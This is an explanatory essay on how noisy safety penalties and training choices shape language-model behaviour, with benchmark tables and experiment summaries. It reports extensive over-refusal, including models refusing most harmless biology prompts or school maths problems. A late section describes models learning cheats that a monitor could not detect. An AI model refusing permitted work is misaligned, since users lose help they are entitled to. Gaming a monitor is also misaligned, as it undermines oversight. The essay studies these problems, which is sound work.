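| OR-Bench-Hard | 6.2 | 32.8 | 9.9 | 25.9 | 19.3 | 7.0 |
| FalseReject | 15.7 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 15.2 |

Current models answer nearly all the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older test set written by hand. Their refusal rates still differ on harder sets, although programs generated many of those prompts and some of the refusals may be justified.

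These figures exclude requests that a separate filter stopped before the model finished answering. For Opus 5, the filter blocked a further 17.4 per cent of OR-Bench-Hard and 13.0 per cent of FalseReject. Across the whole collection, which also included harmful prompts, the filter accounted for half of Opus 5's refusals. Users see a refusal either way, but the filter's mistakes are not evidence of what the model learned from a penalty.

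Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports much lower refusal rates on its own harmless prompts. Its July 2026 system card for Opus 5 describes safety tests that covered 16 policy areas in seven languages and ran without the production filters. Anthropic tested each model once without a system prompt, which gives a model standing instructions, and once with the system prompt it uses on claude.ai.

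| Model | Harmless requests refused, no instructions | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Safe replies to harmful requests, no instructions | Safe replies to harmful requests, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.65% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% | 97.46% | 98.79% |

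The system prompt appears to make Opus 5 refuse about four more harmless requests per thousand and give about 22 fewer harmful replies per thousand harmful requests. Instructions can therefore increase over-refusal without any change in training. The comparison is imperfect because Opus 5 always reasons before answering on claude.ai but did so in only some of the other runs.

A model with a low average refusal rate can still refuse almost all requests on one topic. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested prompts about biological research, asking each one five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless prompts 91.7 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7 per cent of the time. There were only 12 harmless prompts, but these rates are far higher than the rates below 1 per cent found elsewhere. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused at most 0.6 per cent of all prompts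 in their plain form, even though two thirds of those prompts came from the non-benign tiers. Their low over-refusal therefore does not show that they distinguish benign requests from non-benign ones well.

Newer models don't always refuse fewer harmless requests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals.

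### Refusals that spread from training examples

Over-refusal can arise without any penalty. Much safety training is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, including refusals of harmful requests. This training uses no reward or harm classifier, so penalty noise can't affect it.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Early in one model's training, the probability that it would refuse even a request to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10 per cent.

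Lu and colleagues attribute refusals of harmless prompts to the way training on one prompt affects another. Each training example shifts the model's parameters in some direction. If a second prompt would shift them in a similar direction, learning to refuse the first also makes the model more likely to refuse the second. They measured this similarity and found it was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Fine-tuning did little to change the similarity.

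They then added a stage before fine-tuning that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt. The table shows results on harmful requests and on OR-Bench, whose prompts they hadn't used in training.

| Model | Harmless requests answered, usual training | With added stage | Safe replies to harmful requests, usual training | With added stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
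| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

Safety held or nearly held, but the added stage reduced some of the models' abilities. For example, Llama's score on one set of science questions fell from 45 to 39 per cent. Simply adding harmless look-alikes to the fine-tuning data helped less, raising Qwen2.5-7B's rate only to 53 per cent.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the parts of a harmful request that a model learns to associate with refusal. They used a language model to remove only the harmful part of training prompts. For example, a prompt asking how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". After fine-tuning on refusals alone, a Llama 3 model refused all of these cleaned-up requests. When the training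 also included ordinary examples, it refused 71 per cent of the cleaned-up requests and 45 per cent of looser paraphrases.

This suggested using the cleaned-up requests as examples of what to answer. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary ones. They ran the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and again with reinforcement learning, where a fixed rule checked whether answers were harmful. They used a Llama 3 model that had previously been trained to stop refusing requests.

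| Measure | Before training | Fine-tuning, ordinary examples | Fine-tuning, matched examples | Reinforcement learning, ordinary examples | Reinforcement learning, matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard, harmless, refused | 17% | 100% | 59% | 98% | 57% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless, refused | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| School mathematics, refused | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
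| HEx-PHI, harmful, answered | 85% | 0% | 2% | 0.3% | 10% |

Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary examples, without any penalty, left a model that refused 96 per cent of school mathematics problems. Someone who saw only the finished model might easily mistake this for the effect of a noisy penalty.

The reinforcement-learning runs are closer to training with a safety penalty. Both runs used the same rule, so its error rate alone probably doesn't explain why one model refused 98 per cent of OR-Bench-Hard and the other 57 per cent. The difference came from the choice of harmless examples. Training on matched examples also made the model somewhat less safe, since it answered 10 per cent of the harmful HEx-PHI requests, compared with 0.3 per cent for the other model.

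Lu and colleagues and Xue and colleagues both counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, which can give misleading results. When Jordan used a similar method, it gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8 per cent over all prompts, while the judges' rate was 20.9 per cent, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. This error is probably too small to explain the largest gaps in these experiments, but it may explain the smaller ones.

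### Reinforcement learning with a harm classifier

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, used OpenAI's Moderation API, a harm classifier, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. On harmful prompts, the reward for an answer was 1 minus its highest harm score in any category, so a plain refusal would earn nearly the full reward. To stop the model from refusing everything, they added harmless prompts to the training, with a separate reward for helpfulness.

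The Moderation API didn't score answers to these harmless prompts during training, so its false positives couldn't directly train the model to refuse harmless requests. Unless some prompts in the harmful set were really harmless, any over-refusal had to come from the starting model or from the model generalizing from its training on harmful prompts.

To remedy this, Kim and Kumar rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately. On harmful prompts, the reasoning earned up to 0.3 points for exploring harmful interpretations, while the answer still had to be safe. The idea is that a model which works out what a harmful reading would involve can better recognise when a request has a harmless reading. Giving the whole text a single reward worked badly at first, because the reasoning became increasingly harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful.

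They combined safety and compliance into one score,

√((safety² + compliance²)/2)

where safety is the share of attacks the model resisted and compliance is the share of harmless-looking prompts it answered. Separate rewards scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for rewarding only the safety of the answer. This formula is lenient towards over-refusal. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, and one with perfect safety could reach 0.892 while refusing 23 per cent of harmless prompts.

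The model seems to have remained safe. When Kim and Kumar replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text, its answers scored 0.901 for safety on one set of prompts and 0.815 on another, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the ordinary method. However, these scores came from the Moderation API, which the model had also been trained to satisfy. Both methods used the same classifier, so the improvement came from changing what training rewarded, not from more accurate scores.

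### A penalty that applies only above the limit

A different response is to change the penalty itself. Pandit and colleagues replaced Safe RLHF's multiplier with a fixed weight and trained on

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d)

where d is the limit. Below the limit the penalty vanishes, so a model that is already safe enough gains nothing by refusing more. If rewards lie between 0 and R, their theorem implies that a weight of at least R/ε keeps the average cost of the best policy from exceeding the limit by more than ε.

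Noise weakens this advantage because it can switch the penalty on by mistake. Suppose a model's true average cost is below the limit by one standard deviation of the error in each batch's estimate. If that error is normally distributed, the penalty switches on in about 16 per cent of batches. With λ = 10, this has roughly the same effect as a constant penalty weight of 1.6, even though the model already meets the limit.

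The new model was trained with a different penalty from Safe RLHF's and a cost model trained on 2,500 examples labelled simply as safe or unsafe. Human judges found that on XSTest, the Safe RLHF model correctly avoided refusing 221 of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 225 for the new model. Correct refusals of the 200 harmful prompts rose from 179 to 191. Safety improved, but the much more accurate cost model barely reduced over-refusal. This bears directly on whether false positives had caused the earlier refusals, though the change in the penalty could have masked a larger effect.

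In direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts, people preferred the new model for harmlessness 59 per cent of the time and for helpfulness 54 per cent, counting ties as half. The new model also gave safe answers to 106 of 120 jailbreak prompts, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, but this result relies on the new model's own cost model. That measure can also miss a loss of accuracy. One answer presented as safe falsely stated that it is impossible to launder money through a business.

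### From refusals to safe completions

In 2025, OpenAI moved away from training models to either comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to intend. For GPT-5, it used *safe completion*, which evaluates the model's answer instead of the user's intent. This lets a model discuss a biology question in general terms without giving details that would help someone cause harm. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary, describes a penalty that depends on how severe a violation is, combined with a reward for direct or indirect help.

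This gives the model an option between a detailed answer and a refusal. In the medicines example, suppose a general answer earns 1.2 points and the classifier flags it 10 per cent of the time. Its average score is then 0.6, higher than 0 for a refusal or −1.6 for a detailed answer.

But if the classifier reacts to the topic and flags 60 per cent of general answers too, those answers are worth −2.4 points and the model still scores higher by refusing. A penalty that depends on severity helps if it treats these false alarms as minor. If each one loses the model 1 point, a general answer is worth 0.6 points again. Safe completion can therefore reduce the incentive to refuse even with an imperfect classifier, provided that the classifier rarely flags general answers by mistake or the penalty for those mistakes is small.

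According to OwnYourAI, safety improved on *dual-use* requests, which have both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI ran controlled experiments and also compared released models. The controlled experiments are better evidence, because successive releases differ in much more than their safety training. For the same reason, GPT-6 Astra's improvement on both measures can't be credited to any one change in the penalty.

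### Different causes, identical refusals

A model might refuse most harmless questions about pathogens for any of several reasons, and a user would see the same refusals in each case. A few answers might have scored too low by chance early in training, which taught the model to avoid the topic. The harm classifier might give too large a penalty to every answer that names a pathogen, or the training data might have contained many harmful biology questions and few harmless ones. The developer might also have decided that refusing some harmless questions was an acceptable tradeoff.

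Repeating refused prompts doesn't show whether systematic or random error caused the refusals. For each model, Jordan took the refused prompts that were outside the harmful set and repeated them four more times. Under the main counting rule, between 2 and 15 per cent of them got a mixture of refusals and answers, depending on the model, though looser rules gave up to 34.5 per cent. Most prompts therefore got a consistent response. Systematic error could produce this consistency, but random errors during training can also leave a model with a settled habit of refusing.

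Developers are better able to find out why a model refuses harmless requests, because they can check the classifier's scores against careful human labels for each topic and retrain the model with different random seeds. The refused topics should change between runs if random error is responsible, and stay the same if the cause is a biased classifier, unbalanced data or a deliberate policy.

Some refusals are deliberate. Anthropic wrote that it chose a wider safety margin for the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5.1, knowing they would block some harmless uses. In August 2026, it also described retraining Fable 5's biology filter on a more detailed account of what to allow, so that the filter would block far fewer harmless requests. These filters run when people use the model, so their errors are not training penalties.

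Other kinds of poor performance call for similar caution. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on some safety research tasks, but the company did not find the exact cause, so the case is not evidence of harm from noisy penalties.

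## Tests of noise reduction and gradual penalties

The simplest remedy for a noisy penalty is to judge the same behaviour several times and average the results. If n judgments each have an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

More judgments shrink the second term but not the first, which comes from mistakes the judges share. The table shows how much of the original variance remains.

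| Judgments averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 33% | 58% |
| 9 | 11% | 20% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 45% |

The last column is realistic for language models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, were together equivalent to about two independent judges. Assuming all pairs were equally correlated, this implies a ρ of about 0.44, at which an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent judges.

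Running a second detector only on flagged behaviour takes less computation than averaging several detectors' scores for all behaviour. Suppose two detectors each catch 80 per cent of harmful acts and wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless ones, with independent errors. Penalising only what both flag lowers the false positive rate to 1 per cent, but also lowers the share of harmful acts caught to 64 per cent. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar arrangement for task rewards, in which a small model called TinyV rechecks only the answers that a rule has rejected. Rechecking raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6 per cent longer.

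### What baselines and critics remove

One way policy-gradient methods reduce variance is by subtracting a *baseline* from each return. Suppose the robot picks between two jobs with equal probability, and their returns are 102 and 100. In the simplest version of REINFORCE, trying the first job raises the robot's preference for it by 51, and trying the second lowers that preference by 50. The average change is +0.5, which is in the right direction, but each single update is about a hundred times larger. Subtracting a baseline of 101 from each return makes both updates +0.5, which keeps the average the same and removes the variance.

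A baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the action taken. A critic provides a different baseline for each situation, so a lucky starting position isn't mistaken for a good decision. GRPO uses the average score of the group.

None of this removes random error from an individual penalty. If static adds 20 points to one reading, the update above shifts by 10 points with or without the baseline. A critic can reduce such noise if its estimate replaces the rest of the return, because the estimate is based on many past readings. The critic's errors then affect the learner's updates, and uncertainty-aware critics are designed to reduce those errors.

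### How much to spend on each judgment

Timor and colleagues asked whether a fixed budget should go on a few accurate labels or many noisy ones. Let c be the price of labelling one episode and σ²(c) the noise variance at that price. A budget of B pays for B/c episodes, and the bound on the variance that noise adds to the policy update is then proportional to

c × σ²(c) / B

The best price is therefore whichever makes c × σ²(c) smallest, and that depends on how quickly extra money improves the labels. Timor and colleagues worked through three cases:

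- If the variance falls in proportion to 1/c^p, the developer should buy the most accurate labels when p is above 1 and the cheapest when p is below 1. At p = 1 the price makes no difference.
- If the variance falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some price, the developer should pay either that full price or almost nothing. Labels at half the full price are the worst buy.
- If some noise remains at any price, the cheapest labels are best.

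Averaging independent judgments is the p = 1 case, because n judgments cost n times as much as one and divide the variance by n. Judging each episode four times is therefore no better than judging four times as many episodes once. If the judges' errors have a positive correlation ρ, c × σ²(c) grows in proportion to 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so one judgment per episode is best.

This calculation assumes that generating new episodes takes no compute. If generating an answer takes g times as much compute as judging it, the best number of judgments per answer for reducing noise is √(g(1 − ρ)/ρ). For g = 10 and ρ = 0.44, that is between three and four. Including the ordinary variation between episodes would lower the number further, because only more episodes can reduce that variation.

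Cheap labels are worth buying only if their errors average out across episodes before the learner abandons an option.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with GRPO, corrupting the grades at controlled rates and varying the number of answers sampled per question. Models trained on corrupted grades remained less accurate than those trained on exact grades, even with many more answers per question. One likely reason is that flipped grades also shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers, which extra samples don't restore.

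### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a detector errs, a simple formula can undo the average effect of random flips. Let z be 1 when the detector flags something and 0 otherwise, let TPR be the share of harmful acts it flags, and let FPR be its false positive rate. The program replaces z with

(z − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a detector flags 80% of harmful acts and 10% of harmless ones, a flag counts as 1.29 and no flag as −0.14. A harmful act then averages 1 and a harmless one 0. This estimate is unbiased, but its variance is about twice that of the raw flag (1/0.7² ≈ 2.04).

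At λ = 100, random flips of 10 per cent had raised the office robot's average penalty for visiting the shelf from 5 points to 14. The correction brings the average back to 5, so the shelf regains its advantage, although the penalty's standard deviation rises from 35 to 43. But the program should not apply the formula at the dock, where the microphone never raises a false alarm. The absence of a flag there would count as −0.125, so the robot would gain 12.5 points for doing nothing.

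If the flag is the whole score, the correction formula alone has no effect in GRPO, because it only shifts and rescales the scores, and GRPO's standardisation cancels both changes. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore also estimates the standard deviation that exact grades would have had, and divides by that instead. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, needs only the formula. When the flag is part of a combined score and the detector checks every answer, the correction amounts to dividing λ by TPR − FPR.

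The table gives some of the paper's results with Dr. GRPO. The first four rows use simulated flips, and the last two use an existing reward model as the grader.

| Model and test | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Exact grades | Faulty grades | Faulty grades, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, school mathematics | 10% | 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, school mathematics | 40% | 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
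| Llama-3.2-1B, school mathematics | 10% | 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, harder mathematics | 30% | 40% | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, school mathematics | 2% | 39% | – | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, school mathematics | 2% | 39% | – | 52.5% | 59.2% |

The correction helped in every row but usually recovered only part of the loss. Llama scored higher with the correction than with exact grades, which suggests that removing bias was not the only reason for the gain. Without the division, the correction makes the reward part of each update larger, and Egashira and colleagues describe a related correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Tuning the learning rate might therefore produce some of the same gain.

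Another result is a reason to be cautious about the smaller gains. With ordinary GRPO and a real reward model, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.5 per cent without a correction, 72.8 with the plain formula and 79.1 with the full method. In theory, the plain formula leaves GRPO's updates unchanged, so the first two runs should have matched. The 3.7-point gap between them is probably due to chance, and it is larger than the full method's 2.6-point gain over no correction.

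Noise correction also requires estimates of the detector's error rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimated them from a fifth of the training questions, using about 750 correct answers and 750 that the experimenters had deliberately corrupted. A detector may treat artificial mistakes differently from a model's own. By the paper's bound, a developer would need about 1,800 harmful and 1,800 harmless examples to estimate TPR − FPR to within 10 per cent for the detector above, with 95 per cent confidence. Small errors in the estimated false positive rate matter when there is a penalty-free option. If the true rate is 0.12 and the developer uses 0.10, each harmless act still receives an average penalty of 0.029λ.

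*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) derives an unbiased correction of this kind, called the backward correction. It also derives a forward correction, which needs only the share of correct answers that are wrongly rejected. A small language model estimated that share during training by rechecking some of the rejected answers. Cai and colleagues found that models learned faster with the forward correction and that training remained stable under heavier noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a grader wrongly rejected answers because of their format, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders.

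### When errors depend on the input

Correcting a penalty with a single pair of error rates can make it worse if the errors are concentrated on certain topics. The earlier harm classifier wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless answers overall, but 60 per cent of those about medicines. If it catches 80 per cent of harmful answers, a correction based on the overall rates raises the average flag on harmless answers about medicines from 0.60 to (0.60 − 0.03)/0.77, or 0.74. At 6 points per flag, the average penalty on those answers rises from 3.6 points to 4.4, which further strengthens the incentive to refuse.

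The corrections failed in an experiment with errors of this sort. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a mathematics model with an answer key in which half the entries were wrong answers that a model had produced. Cai and colleagues' forward correction did about as well as plain GRPO and scored more than 3 points below training with a clean key. Four other modifications of GRPO didn't help either. Gupta and Joshi add that the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

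Correcting the labels worked better. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples of turning questions into database queries. Across five models, accuracy was 5 to 12 points higher after training on the corrected examples than on the originals. Estimating a separate error rate for each topic might also help a harm classifier, but that would require enough careful labels for every topic, including rare ones.

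Occasional exact checks can limit the damage. Gupta and Joshi report that, in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using an exact grader every tenth step kept accuracy from plateauing, though improvement was still delayed. Preventing a collapse required an exact grader every second step, and even then the model kept producing the phrase that the faulty grader had wrongly rewarded.

### Variance that the learner needs

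Reducing the variance of a penalty is a mistake when the variance shows which behaviour is safer. If a cost model gives every episode a cost of 20, each cost equals the average, so the costs can't guide the policy update. The variance of measured costs includes useful variance between the average costs of different behaviours and noise between readings of the same behaviour. Averaging several judgments of one episode reduces only the noise, while smoothing costs across different episodes also reduces the useful variance.

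*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* learns costs from people who compare pairs of episodes and label each episode safe or unsafe. Its training rewards the cost model for

ζ × (variance of estimated costs) / (entropy of preference labels)

where ζ sets the strength of this term. The variance here is between episodes, and the rest of the training objective ties the costs to people's judgments, so that arbitrary differences don't pay. The entropy is meant to represent noise, but it measures how evenly the labels are split. It can be high even when every label is right.

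The paper tested several values of ζ on a Safety Gymnasium task in which a robot must reach a goal within a cost limit of 20. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

| ζ | Return, mid-training | Cost, mid-training | Final return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.1 | 24.8 | 20.7 | 18.4 |
| 0.00001 | 22.5 | 24.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 |
| 0.001 | 22.9 | 18.4 | 23.4 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 17.9 | 6.5 | 21.9 |

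At ζ = 0.001, the robot met the limit earlier than it did without the extra term and ended with a higher return at about the same cost. At ζ = 0.01, it lost most of its return with no gain in safety, and still finished above the limit. This was probably because the extra term exaggerated the differences between costs. Random error in people's judgments doesn't explain the result, because the method assumes noise-free feedback.

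The same paper suggests that RLSF, an earlier preference-based method, overestimated costs and so became too conservative on a button-pressing task. With a cost limit of 40, RLSF ended with a return of −2.0 and a cost of 4.3, while training on exact costs gave a return of 9.0 and a cost of 38.3. The paper's own method repeatedly compares the predicted share of unsafe episodes with the share that people label unsafe, and adjusts the cost model to close the gap. It reached a return of 8.7 at a cost of 37.5.

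### Raising the penalty gradually

*Annealing* a penalty means starting training with a small λ and raising it over time. In the neural-network version of attainable utility preservation, λ rose linearly from 0.001 to 0.1. Turner and colleagues wanted the agent to learn the task first, then look for ways to earn the same reward with fewer side effects. If an agent faces the full penalty before it has learned to earn any reward, doing nothing may be the best policy it knows.

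Annealing should also weaken the hot stove effect. When λ is a hundredth of its final value, so is the standard deviation of the noise in the penalty, and a few bad readings are unlikely to outweigh the task reward. By the time the noise reaches full size, the agent's estimates are based on many readings. This protection fades if the agent uses a constant step size, because old readings gradually lose their weight in the estimates. In the earlier calculation, the robot with static in its microphone spent 30 per cent of rounds on the shelf in the long run. That share depends only on the final noise, so annealing wouldn't change it.

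Raising the penalty weight λ gradually doesn't change which policy scores best at its final value. Turner and colleagues' agents still stopped moving when the final weight was high, and the first SafeLife agents still failed in levels with spawners, even though both were trained with gradual schedules.

An experiment to measure what a schedule contributes should compare a rising λ with a constant λ equal to its final value. Several recent experiments come close to this, including *TherapyGym* (2026), which trained therapy chatbots using GRPO with a constant penalty for unsafe replies. Weights of 0.2 and 1.0 often pushed the total reward below zero early on and destabilised training, so the final weight was 0.1. The violation rate was 0.13 with the penalty and 0.43 without it. Annealing is supposed to prevent the early instability, but the sweep included only constant weights.

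Pandit and colleagues compared a weight λ that varied between 3 and 10 with a constant λ of 30. The constant weight brought every answer below the harm threshold, but it also suppressed safe and useful answers. The varying weight brought nearly half of the unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts below the threshold. Because the constant weight was always at least three times as large, its size could explain the whole difference.

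*Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tested the effect of a rising penalty on its own, though in a search for good designs rather than in reinforcement learning. The penalty weight grew with the fourth root of the number of steps, so a tenfold increase took 10,000 steps. On two problems, this schedule matched or beat the best of four constant weights between 1 and 1,000. Its main benefit was removing the need to find the right constant in advance.

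*SafeExplorer* (2026) tested a schedule in reinforcement learning, but the schedule changed the radius of a safe region rather than a penalty weight. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the schedule earned a reward of 3,855 with about 15 falls during training. Constant radii led to 1,400 to 5,000 falls and rewards of about 2,300 to 3,900. On another robot, a well-chosen constant radius did about as well as the schedule.

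A penalty can also follow the measured cost instead of a timetable. Yu and colleagues compared an adaptive penalty of this kind with one that used a fixed margin at half the cost limit. On a simulated four-legged robot, violations fell from 24.8 to 6.7 per cent with almost the same reward. On a swimming robot, they fell from 74.1 to 27.1 per cent and the reward rose. But unlike a timetable, an adaptive penalty reacts to noise in the measured cost.

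### Dropping flagged samples

A developer can also leave flagged samples out of training instead of penalising them. A false alarm then wastes a sample but doesn't lower any score. In the medicines example, penalties made refusing the better choice. If training drops the flagged answers instead, the remaining 40 per cent of useful answers still score 2 points each, so the model keeps its incentive to answer, though it learns more slowly.

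The drawback is that dropping samples never makes a harmful act unrewarding. In the programming task, if a 90 per cent accurate monitor only removed the cheats it caught, one in ten would still get through and earn 3.5 points, compared with 1.55 for an honest attempt. Training would therefore continue to favour cheating, but less strongly.

Wong and colleagues compared dropping the answers that a monitor flagged with penalising them. When the monitor was a probe, dropping flagged answers prevented the shift in the model's internal activations that penalties had caused, but the model still learned cheats that the probe had never been able to recognise. When the monitor was a language-model judge, dropping answers worked no better than penalising them. In general, the less a monitor contributed to the reward, the less it suppressed cheating.

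Training can also drop samples whose *grades* look doubtful. In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model on school mathematics using a faulty grader. Their method trains on an answer if its grade looks reliable, sends borderline cases to a second grader, and drops the rest. The table compares it with several alternatives, using three random seeds.

| Method | Accuracy | Updates used | Used updates that pointed the wrong way |
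|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything | 70.5% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Drop at random | 69.8% | 41% | 9.6% |
| Correct for error rates | 72.4% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Drop by a simple threshold | 72.7% | 38% | 12.4% |
| Second grader for every answer | 73.5% | 74% | 6.7% |
| Full method | 74.1% | 41% | 7.0% |

Randomly dropping almost three fifths of the updates lowered accuracy by less than a point. Hu and colleagues attribute their method's gain to choosing better updates. But the simple threshold also beat using every update, by 2.2 points, even though a larger share of the updates it kept pointed the wrong way. Fewer errors among the remaining updates therefore can't be the whole explanation.

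This grader judged correctness, not safety, and its doubtful grades covered more than one subject. If a harm classifier's doubtful scores were mostly about medicines, dropping them would leave the model with few updates on that topic. The model would then largely keep the habits it had before training, whether those were careless answers or needless refusals.
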